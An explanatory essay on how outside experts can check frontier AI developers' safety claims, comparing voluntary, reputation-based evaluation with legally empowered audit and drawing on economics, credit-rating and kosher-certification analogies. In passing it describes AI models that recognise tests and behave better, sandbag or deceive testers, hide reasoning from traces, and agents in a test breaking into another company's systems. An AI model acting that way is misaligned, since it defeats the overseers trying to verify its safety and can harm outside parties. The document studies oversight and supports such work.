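# Reputation or Legal Powers: How Independent Experts Can Check AI Developers' Safety Claims

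## What independent oversight of AI developers is, and where its force comes from

Independent oversight of AI developers means checking, from outside the company, whether a developer's statements about the safety of its systems are true. Developers here are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their safety claims concern what a model can do, how it behaves, and how well the safeguards around it work. Those who check the claims include nonprofits, consultancies and government institutes, and most of them work with the developer's permission. An open question in AI policy is whether checks that depend on permission can stay credible, or whether the checkers need legal powers like those of public auditors.

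The question arises because an AI developer knows much more about its own models and operations than anyone else does. It knows which models it has trained but not released, what went into training them, and what has recently gone wrong inside the company. Customers, journalists and legislators know only what the company publishes and what they can learn by using the product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that readers can rarely tell from public information exactly what conditions a test was run under, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Several of them work for organisations that could expect to carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal, but the developers themselves concede its basic point.

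Brundage and colleagues also expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may run a dangerous system only internally, or release it only to selected customers. They may publish less about risks for fear that criminals will use the details. As systems grow more complex, their final answers reveal less about how they reached them. A capable enough model might also deceive its testers or deliberately do badly on a test.

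Full publication would close the gap, but no developer offers it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it holds back some material because it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second is more awkward because trade secrets can also be evidence about risk. Developers and evaluators have clashed over this in negotiations, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The usual compromise is to let an expert third party see the confidential material and tell the public what it concludes, as companies already do with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories.

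### Evaluation, audit and oversight

Much of the confusion in this field comes from calling every outside look at a model an audit.

In an evaluation, researchers test a model by giving it questions or staged situations and studying its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Some evaluations measure capability, in hacking or biology for instance, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Some writers also use the word for reviews of a company's safety procedures. Test results can be valuable, but they are most reliable for the conditions tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond those conditions. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better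 as a result.

In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses requests for help with biological weapons. An evaluator would send such requests and count the refusals. An auditor would also check whether the tested model is the one customers get, whether some customers have a version without the safeguard, and whether the company's internal record of failures matches its public claim. To do this, the auditor would need to read documents and talk to staff as well as use the model.

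An audit is worth less the more the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to reflect this. The lowest matches the best current practice, while the highest would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons, so even a law requiring audits at those levels could not yet secure them.

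Oversight is an ongoing role, and audits and evaluations are among its tools. An oversight body keeps following the company between product releases, learns of incidents, and works in a setting where finding a fault has consequences. This continuity matters a good deal in AI because a developer can change a model or its safeguards soon after an audit, and an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

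### The four working parts

Oversight has four parts, and any one can fail while the others work. *Access* is which models, data, documents and staff the oversight body can see. *Publication* is what it can tell the public, and when. *Independence* concerns who chooses, pays and staffs the body, and whether those people stand to lose from an unwelcome finding. The last part is *what follows a finding*, which may be a repair, a delayed release, a fine or nothing.

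An outside test can involve little oversight, as an early case shows. In 2023, the team that later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was still part of the Alignment Research Center. It tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some observers came to see it as an auditor. In a later correction, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model, and that it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described the work as informal pilots, or research collaborations.

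METR's reasons match the four parts closely. On access, OpenAI had let the team test several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and had not let it fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). OpenAI acknowledged that both limits mattered, noting that the final version had improvements relevant to the weaknesses that had held the earlier ones back. On publication, METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. On consequences, there was no formal expectation that the results would inform a decision to release. METR did not list independence among the defects, but it disclosed that the companies had given it non-public access and free computing credits for its research.

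Public statements from that period could make these evaluations sound like a stronger check than they were. Dario Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the company had "submitted its models to independent evaluators". If he meant METR's pilot, the statement was accurate, but a senator could still have believed that the models had undergone a check that METR itself denied having provided.

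### Who can refuse

The two models of oversight differ in who can refuse at each of the four parts. In the reputation model, the developer agrees to give access, and a finding has force only because people believe the oversight body that makes it. In the legal-enforcement model, a statute gives the body a right to information, a power to impose or trigger sanctions, or both.

| Part | Reputation model | Legal-enforcement model, with full powers |
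|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer can refuse, narrow the scope or end the arrangement. | The developer cannot lawfully refuse anything within the statute's scope. |
| Publication | The developer can hold back whatever the contract allows; the evaluator can refuse to sign such a contract. | The statute settles what the body publishes and what stays secret. |
| Independence | The developer can turn down one evaluator and pick another. | The developer has no say in who examines it; the state appoints and funds the body, and can refuse it money. |
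| What follows a finding | The developer can refuse to act, at the price of lost trust. | Refusal to act brings a penalty or another consequence fixed in law. |

Under the reputation model, the evaluator can withdraw and say publicly that it has done so. That threat works only if the withdrawal would embarrass the developer and no contract forbids the evaluator to disclose it.

Few bodies hold all the powers in the right-hand column. Access and sanction, the two that people most often confuse, are separate powers, and a body can have a legal right to obtain information without any right to punish. Fiscal councils, the public bodies that independently assess government finances, often have a legal right to official information but cannot make a government change its budget. Audit regulators can both inspect accounting firms and penalise them. An authority might also have the power to fine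 a company for a false safety claim but no right to inspect the company, so it would have to wait for a leak or an accident to expose the claim.

Different bodies can also hold the two powers. In a proposal from earlier in 2026, which The Decoder summarised, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, who would report their findings, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. He modelled the proposal on aircraft inspection.

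A government body does not belong to the legal-enforcement model simply because it is part of the state. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets federal officials vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers can refuse to take part (Newsday, 2026). The public also gets little information to judge by. In an open letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates objected that the framework for these reviews was itself confidential. If officials do not publish what they find, their access may well help them, but it does not give anyone else a reason to believe a safety claim.

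The case for legal powers rests largely on bargaining strength. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms, and that only a law requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be would change this. Brundage and colleagues describe the same imbalance. Developers grant non-public access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors to do most of the work, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity or speed. The two positions are compatible, since a statute could require developers to grant access and leave the evaluations to private experts.

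### The voluntary agreements of 2026

For some time after METR's correction, mostly specialists argued about this, until an accident brought the argument to the heads of the companies.

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then documented the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

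*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, cited the incident as one of two reasons to slow the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The first step in Amodei's plan, and the only one Anthropic committed to on its own, was to give ongoing, "employee-like" access to embedded evaluators, meaning outside staff who work within the company. They would verify that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the idea good and promised that his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

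Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic has since conceded that the parallel is imperfect. The decisive difference here is that a bank supervisor answers to a public authority and cannot be dismissed by the bank, while an embedded evaluator is there at the developer's invitation. The pledge greatly improved access, at least on paper, but the developer could still refuse it. Six days after the pledge, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

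President Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page document is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves".

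The signatories promise four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outsider's task, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Because the company designs the controls, an auditor could do this job faithfully by checking that they run as the company meant them to, without ever asking whether they are good enough. Brundage and colleagues had warned months earlier that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards for companies to meet, but the signatories agreed only to get together and work some out.

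The clauses give little detail on the four working parts. They don't list what the auditor may see. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the clauses don't mention a public version. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner and agree the procedure with it. The board committee must see that the company fixes any faults, but nobody outside has power to act if that doesn't happen. The accord adds to the September pledges by bringing in more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are now on record as accepting some form of outside assessment and can expect questions if none appears.

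The signatories also acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Without waiting for that, Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The terms give the company no veto over METR's findings but let it require narrow redactions. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive called for federal-style legislation on frontier AI, with testing and auditing, along with embedded evaluators, among its five principles (Amodei, 2026).

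## How reputation can keep a checker honest, and when it fails

METR's staff at Anthropic now report on a company whose permission they need to stay there. Financial auditors have long worked in a similar position, and economists have tried to work out when someone in it will report bad news. Their answers depend on what the checker stands to lose, and don't assume that auditors are unusually honest.

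Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, gave one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality in 1981. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng quote it in *Measuring Audit Quality*: the joint probability that auditors both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and ...". In other words,

audit quality = chance of finding a problem × chance of reporting it once found.

An evaluator that catches eight in ten serious problems and reports half of those scores 0.4, the same as one that catches four in ten and reports them all. Both give the public equally many false all-clears, but they need different remedies. Better access would help the second evaluator find more problems, but it wouldn't stop the first from hiding what it finds. An evaluator can also avoid having to decide whether to report a problem by not looking where one is likely to be.

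### What a false report costs

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise that no court will enforce. In their model, customers cannot judge a product's quality before they buy it, and they can punish a firm only by no longer buying from it. A firm that sells shoddy goods at the price of good ones makes an extra profit once, but word spreads and it loses all later customers for high-quality goods. Honesty is more profitable only if the future profits the firm would lose, discounted to today's value, exceed that one-time gain.

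In a perfectly competitive market, the price only just covers the cost of good products, so a firm has no future profits to protect. It will therefore cheat even though every customer will hear of it. To get good quality, customers have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money".

An evaluator sells something similar, a report whose honesty the reader cannot judge by reading it. The temptation to shade the report comes from whatever the developer could take away, such as fees, access or next year's contract. Klein and Leffler's basic model assumes that every customer learns of the fraud, which is too generous here because a buried finding may stay buried. If we add a probability to allow for that, honest reporting pays when

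q × V > A

where q is the chance that the concealment later comes out, V is the future standing the evaluator would then lose (including the work that depends on it), and A is what the client can withdraw.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 10 and A is 2. If q, the chance of getting caught, is 0.3, the expected loss from concealment is 3, more than the 2 it saves, so the evaluator does better to report. If q falls to 0.1 while the evaluator's reputation and client stay the same, the expected loss is only 1, and the evaluator does better to keep quiet. The switch comes at q = 0.2, which is A divided by V.

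Klein and Leffler's paper also suggests what makes V large. Firms spend money on ornate signs and luxurious shops that would lose their value if customers left, and this spending works like collateral. An evaluator's nearest equivalent is probably years of work published under a name that has value only while people trust it.

A firm also cares less about a loss ten years away than about one next month. In the extreme case, everyone knows when the firm will close, and it will cheat in its final period because it has no later sales to lose. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality in that period, so the firm has nothing to protect in the period before and will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the start. Reputation can still work if the closing date is uncertain. This problem is therefore more serious for an evaluator funded by one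 grant with a fixed end date than for a large accounting firm.

Klein and Leffler assume that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. Many evaluators surely do, so the condition may be too pessimistic about them. It is still a sensible test of an oversight system, which has to work with whoever holds the job later.

### Why a developer would agree to a check

Refusing a review might not help a developer with something to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of the argument behind this in 1981.

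In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot lie. If he leaves something out, a sensible buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with what he did tell her. The salesman therefore does best to disclose everything. As Harbaugh and To (2005) put it, he must reveal even mediocre or bad news to avoid the perception that he has something worse.

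Suppose three developers' models have risk scores of 10, 40 and 70, where higher is worse. The public knows that these scores are equally common among developers, but not which developer has which score. Without any reviews, it assumes each developer has the average score, 40. The developer at 10 therefore gains by inviting an evaluator in. The public then knows that the remaining developers are at 40 or 70 and assumes 55 for each, so the developer at 40 also gains by inviting an evaluator in. Only the developer at 70 is then left unreviewed, and the public can infer its score, so it gains nothing by refusing a review.

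According to Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching slides, this result assumes that everyone knows the silent party has information to disclose and that disclosure costs nothing.

This inference fails if the public can't see who refused. Suppose evaluators have only enough staff to approach half of all developers, chosen at random, and nobody announces which ones. Developers at 10 and 40 still accept when asked, but a silent developer may now be one that nobody asked. For every four silent developers, on average, two are at 70, one is at 40 and one is at 10, so the public's best guess about any of them is 47.5. A developer at 70 can therefore refuse and be judged as if it were at 47.5. It can also avoid being identified through a silent exit, in which it withdraws from a review without telling the public.

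If disclosure is expensive, a party may also stay silent because its news is not good enough to justify the expense, according to Duke University's slides. AI developers can point to trade secrets and to details that criminals might use, so a fairly safe developer and a dangerous one could give the same reason for refusing. Very good performers may also see no need to prove themselves. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while relatively good ones did so to stand out from worse ones, so a restaurant's silence did not necessarily mean poor hygiene.

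Milgrom recognised that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme form of verification. Outsiders cannot verify that statement when an AI developer makes it, though an auditor with wide access can at least look for what the developer has left out.

He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one reported, so she isn't fooled, but she doesn't learn how much worse the missing facts are. Similarly, if a developer ran fifty safety tests and publicised its best five, readers would be right to be sceptical but would still know little about the other forty-five.

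### Two failures among trusted checkers

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will default, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three main agencies gave favourable grades to securities built from subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). Many of these securities later collapsed in value. The agencies told their critics that their reputation was at stake, so they would not have been lax on purpose. Supporters of voluntary AI evaluation make a similar argument.

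Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined the claim that reputation keeps rating agencies honest, using a formal model of an agency that issues ratings repeatedly and has a reputation to lose. They found that the claim holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and if its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

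That last result arises because an agency with an excellent name can charge the most for a top grade, even though it also has the most to lose. Investors believe the grade, so issuers will pay well for it, and at some point the agency can earn more by inflating grades than by preserving its reputation. In the reputation condition, a boom in complex products raises A, while a healthy business in ordinary corporate bonds raises V, because an agency caught inflating grades could lose that business as well.

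Mathis and colleagues report that, other things equal, the proportion of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA, the highest grade, rose over the preceding eight years. This is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it, because honest analysts who were too optimistic about house prices could have produced the same trend.

Ratings could have become inflated even if every agency was honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model issuers who can see several ratings and publish only the most favourable. Ratings of a simple asset are similar, so issuers gain little by shopping around, but ratings of a complex asset can differ enough to make it worthwhile. The published ratings are then too high on average, even if each agency did its best. The same bias would arise if an AI developer commissioned several evaluations and published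 only the most favourable.

VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings* argues that wanting a good reputation is also different from wanting to be right. A checker looks less incompetent when everyone else makes the same mistake, because it can say that nobody saw the problem coming. Concern for its reputation may therefore keep a checker close to the prevailing opinion, which makes it least useful when that opinion is wrong.

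The agencies' reputations did eventually suffer. According to deHaan's *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2016), the heads of all three told Congress in 2008 that "incredible failures" had left their ratings of these products no longer believable. He thinks the damage plausibly spread to their ratings of ordinary companies, which carry the same brands. But the damage came years after the fees, and it hit all three agencies at once. An investor who had lost faith in one had no large, untainted rival to turn to, which must have limited what each agency lost.

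Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. Clients left in large numbers, and by the end of August Andersen had given up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

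This case suggests that the threat of ruin can fail to discipline auditors, although people often cite it as proof that reputation works. V was the entire firm and Enron was only one client, though a big one, so honest reporting should easily have been more profitable. One likely explanation is that particular partners, rather than the firm as a whole, decided how to treat Enron. For a partner whose career depended on the Enron account, A was large, while most of the reputation at risk belonged to colleagues elsewhere. The condition therefore has to hold for the person who signs the report as well as for the organisation.

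Those partners may also have thought exposure unlikely. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misreported accounts (17%) and was significantly less likely to charge the largest firms. They point out that auditors are unlikely to have been complicit in every case and that large firms may do better audits. The 17% is also not an estimate of q, because it excludes misreporting that never surfaced. Still, it shows that a client's fraud can become public without the auditor being charged.

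Legal action also contributed a lot to Andersen's collapse. Its clients were leaving a firm under criminal indictment, so nobody can say how many would have left over its work for Enron alone. Congress created a public regulator for auditors the same year rather than rely on reputation.

### A market where reputation works

Kosher food meets Jewish dietary law. Nobody can tell by looking at a cake mix whether it is kosher, so American shoppers rely on a symbol that a private agency allows the manufacturer to print on the box. According to *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014), they have good reason to rely on it, but kosher claims used to be less reliable. In 1925, New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. Trade associations and consumer advocates put the figure at 50 to 65%. By the late 1930s, the city and state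 together had sixteen kosher inspectors for the city's 18,000 food businesses.

Packaged food made cheating on kosher rules much less profitable. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer and constant supervision, so a butcher could save a lot by selling ordinary meat at the kosher price. A factory that makes cake mix needs only an initial inspection and periodic visits, and it can spread the cost over many thousands of boxes.

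Manufacturers had been paying individual rabbis directly. The Orthodox Union, which became the largest certification agency, instead paid its inspectors fixed salaries that did not depend on whether a product passed. It also marked approved products with a distinctive symbol instead of the generic "K". Between 1945 and 1970 it grew from 37 client companies to 475, and by then it could afford to lose a manufacturer that objected to its standards.

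Mistakes in kosher certification now seem to be rare. By its own figures, the Orthodox Union certifies about half a million products a year, and its lawyers investigate around 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and take action in about 50. New York State found only four violations of its kosher fraud law in more than 3,700 inspections at nearly 900 factories between 2005 and 2010. Lytton does not treat these figures as conclusive. An objective error rate is hard to establish, partly because rabbis disagree about some of the standards.

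Kosher certification agencies have demanding customers. Religious Jews make up only 8% of the people who seek out kosher food, but they read labels closely, telephone the agencies about suspicious products and warn others in their communities. The agencies also check one another, because a product is kosher only if its ingredients are. An agency that certifies ice cream, for example, depends on whichever agency certified the vanilla extract. Each major agency publishes several alerts a month about mislabelled products, including its own mistakes. An industry expert whom Lytton quotes thinks these admissions make consumers trust the agencies more.

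Competition between agencies seemed to have made kosher certification much more reliable by the 1980s, but then a scandal over vinegar worried many consumers, as Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System* recounts. Certifiers also have reasons besides reputation to be honest. Prosecutors and civil courts can act against the most egregious frauds, and many certifiers believe that causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food is a grievous sin. Klein and Leffler leave out this kind of moral motive, since they assume that managers maximise wealth.

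Competition can also drive standards down. Lytton contrasts the kosher agencies with a private food-safety auditor that rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak. Nine people died and more than 22,000 fell ill. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents, holes in the roof and pools of stagnant water at two of the company's plants. Observant Jews know which agency's symbol is on the box, but few people who eat peanut butter could name the firm that audited the factory.

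### Which conditions hold for AI

Kosher certification has four advantages that the rating agencies mostly lacked: errors come to light, certifiers have many clients, rivals watch one another, and buyers care. MacLeod, comparing reputation with legal enforcement, also finds that how efficiently mechanisms like Klein and Leffler's work depends heavily on what people are buying and selling. A hamburger chain can rely on its reputation because customers notice a bad hamburger at once and come back often for good ones. Assurance about AI safety is much less like that, though how much less depends on the claim.

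If a developer says that its public chatbot refuses certain requests, anyone with an account can check by trying them. An evaluator that had hidden a glaring weakness would probably look foolish within weeks, so q is high. But outsiders can't test claims about a model that the company uses only internally. Serious failures are also rare, so a weak safeguard could go years without facing the attack it was meant to stop, and during that time an evaluator that wrongly approved it would look as good as one that had been right.

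Even a disaster might not expose an evaluator that had kept quiet about a fault. Models change after evaluation and may behave better under test, so the evaluator could say that the fault was new or impossible to detect. The developer owns the records that would contradict this. A kosher agency can't make that excuse when a product it certified lists a forbidden ingredient on the box. Some AI accidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face in July, have outside victims and are harder to keep secret. But they can show whether an evaluator was honest only after the harm is done, and a useful checker would have warned people beforehand.

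Reputation also depends on buyers valuing the checker's approval. A kosher market analyst cited by the Cato Institute estimates that certification accounts for 2 to 20% of a typical product's sales, so manufacturers have a reason to want a symbol that people trust. Nobody yet knows whether a credible safety review would increase sales of AI products in the same way. Many of the people hurt by a serious failure may never have been customers.

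Insurers might take the place of the demanding shopper, as they did in fire safety, the other success that Lytton describes. To get cover, policyholders had to use building materials that Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, had approved. Insurers also investigated fires for signs that it had approved unsafe materials, and fires in American cities were frequent enough for them to learn from. Insurers of AI developers could learn from ordinary security breaches and fraud, but they would have little evidence about the worst cases.

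Rival evaluators have a motive to watch one another, since a scandal at one would make people doubt the rest. They can repeat each other's tests on a public model. But they can check work on an internal model or a confidential incident report only if the developer gives them access too, and a developer that is happy with a lenient evaluator has no reason to invite a stricter one.

The shortage of clients may be the hardest condition to change. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas the Orthodox Union had hundreds of clients by 1970. An evaluator that offends one developer loses a large share of its potential clients, and the others will notice. Turning down fees is of limited help because A also includes access, and even a well-funded evaluator has little to report if it has no models to examine.

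A small nonprofit's reputation, however, may be nearly all it has, so V can be high. METR gave up some prestige when it denied having audited GPT-4, as one would expect of an organisation that valued its long-term credibility. But V has to be very high to make up for a large A. If A, the harm to an evaluator from losing a developer's cooperation, were 6 instead of 2 and V were still 10, honest reporting would be in the evaluator's interest only if the chance of exposure were above 60%.

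## What evaluators can see when access is voluntary

In DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, a checker has to find a problem before it can decide whether to report it. What it finds depends heavily on what the developer lets it see. Voluntary access to AI developers falls roughly into six increasing levels: the public product, unreleased models, the models' reasoning traces, internal documents, interviews with staff, and employee-level access, which can include a desk in the developer's office. Agreements sometimes skip a level, but evaluators with more access generally have to take fewer of the developer's claims on trust.

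### Testing the models

Evaluators need no special permission to use a developer's public products. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that METR evaluated in early 2025 without the company's involvement.

OpenAI divides the claims that evaluations usually test into three groups: what a model can do, how well its safeguards withstand a particular attack, and how it compares with other models under the same conditions. An evaluator with a public account can attack the safeguards and compare released models. Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure this way, because when a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, the evaluator can't tell how much it could have said about them.

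A test that finds no failures is stronger evidence if the evaluator has sent more requests. Suppose it sends 1,000 requests for dangerous help, drawn at random from the kinds that users send, and the model refuses every one. If the model's true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but that may not be low enough. If users sent ten million such requests a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.03%, the evaluator would need about 10,000 requests, all refused. The calculation also does not cover an attacker who searches for an unusual request that works.

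More queries can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this trade-off. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied the probes' access to the model's internals, number of queries to the model, and computing capacity. The lowest level of access provided only the model's output. The next level provided the raw scores behind the output, and higher levels provided the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

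One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups on average. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models for this test and allowed the probes 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Queries and computing capacity improved the estimates more than access did. That makes sense for a claim about average outward behaviour, and it suggests that an evaluator could check a published refusal rate quite well from outside if the developer allowed enough requests.

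Evaluators cannot use a customer account to test models that the developer has not released. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined, among other things, how well the model could work on its own for long periods, whether it schemed or deceived, and how capable it was at hacking and planning laboratory work. Evaluators with this access can test claims about a forthcoming product while there is still time to fix it, as well as claims about models that the company uses only internally. But they have to trust the developer to tell them which version they are testing. METR's early tests of GPT-4, for example, did not include the final model.

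A dishonest developer could also tamper with the answers. In another task, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's hidden layers was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. An evaluator that sees only outputs would therefore struggle to catch this kind of cheating. The evaluator would probably also need to take the hidden-layer readings itself, since a developer that swapped answers could alter the readings too. The models in this experiment were small programs that sort inputs into categories, so the result may not apply to the large language models that the main developers build.

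Many current models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of it. An evaluator with the full trace can look for signs that the model recognised a test or planned to mislead the user, which the final answer might not reveal. A trace without such signs doesn't prove that the model is honest, because it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

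A model's hidden layers may hold further evidence. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four large language models. Access to a first hidden layer made the crucial difference, while extra queries and computing capacity helped modestly. On kinds of lies that were not in the training data, deeper access did not always help, though more computing capacity still did. Real evaluators would face much the same problem, since they wouldn't know beforehand what kind of lie to expect.

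Evaluators could use these results in negotiations. If a developer refuses to show a model's internals, an evaluator can ask for more queries or computing power instead, and for some claims it would lose little. For other claims, it should insist on seeing the internals. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which one team had a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its training data, while another could only send it queries. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective.

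### Examining the company

Many safety claims are about people and procedures, and testing a model cannot verify them. A developer may say that staff review every warning from its monitoring software, or that senior managers saw the test results before a release. Goyal and colleagues did not measure how much documents, interviews or employee-level access help an auditor, though they think their method could extend to documents and logs. For now, the evidence about these kinds of access comes from individual cases.

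Evaluators with access to internal documents can check the material behind a published summary. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on automated R&D, meaning AI systems that do research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and an internal survey on the use of its models. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR.

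METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought the survey results, in particular, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the questions' level of detail and framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Someone who had read only Anthropic's summary would probably have found some of these faults hard to spot.

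Documents contain only what somebody decided to write down, and the developer usually decides which ones to hand over. Like Milgrom's salesman, the developer can mislead an evaluator without lying, by leaving things out.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. For its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. An interviewer can ask whether people follow the written procedure and what else to examine. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. But employees may worry about their jobs, and a company that picks the interviewees can leave out its internal critics.

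At any of these levels of access, an evaluator mostly has to request information, so it has to know that the information exists. With full employee-level access, it could search internal systems, read staff discussions and follow up on anything odd. This matters most for claims that something has *not* happened, such as a developer's assurance that it has had no similar incidents. Documents the developer has selected can't prove such a claim. Neither can a search, since staff may have discussed an incident only in person, but a search gives the evaluator a reasonable chance of finding a counterexample.

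Few organisations are likely to get that much access. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with many outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. A developer could use both.

### The METR pilot and silent exit

The broadest voluntary exercise so far was a pilot METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own, without anyone's knowledge or permission.

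Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw chains of thought. Each also shared extensive non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. METR also wrote the public report, after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

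METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and it chose a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of waiting for a product release. A company therefore couldn't keep a powerful model out of the assessment just by not selling it. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

The pilot reached the first three rungs of the ladder and part of the fourth, but METR depended on the companies for information about their internal practices. For Anthropic, METR could also draw on a separate exercise, started by a staff member, in which an embedded outsider looked for weaknesses.

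Any company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers of the report see four names but can't tell whether METR started with four companies or five, so they can't treat a developer's absence as bad news the way Milgrom's buyer would.

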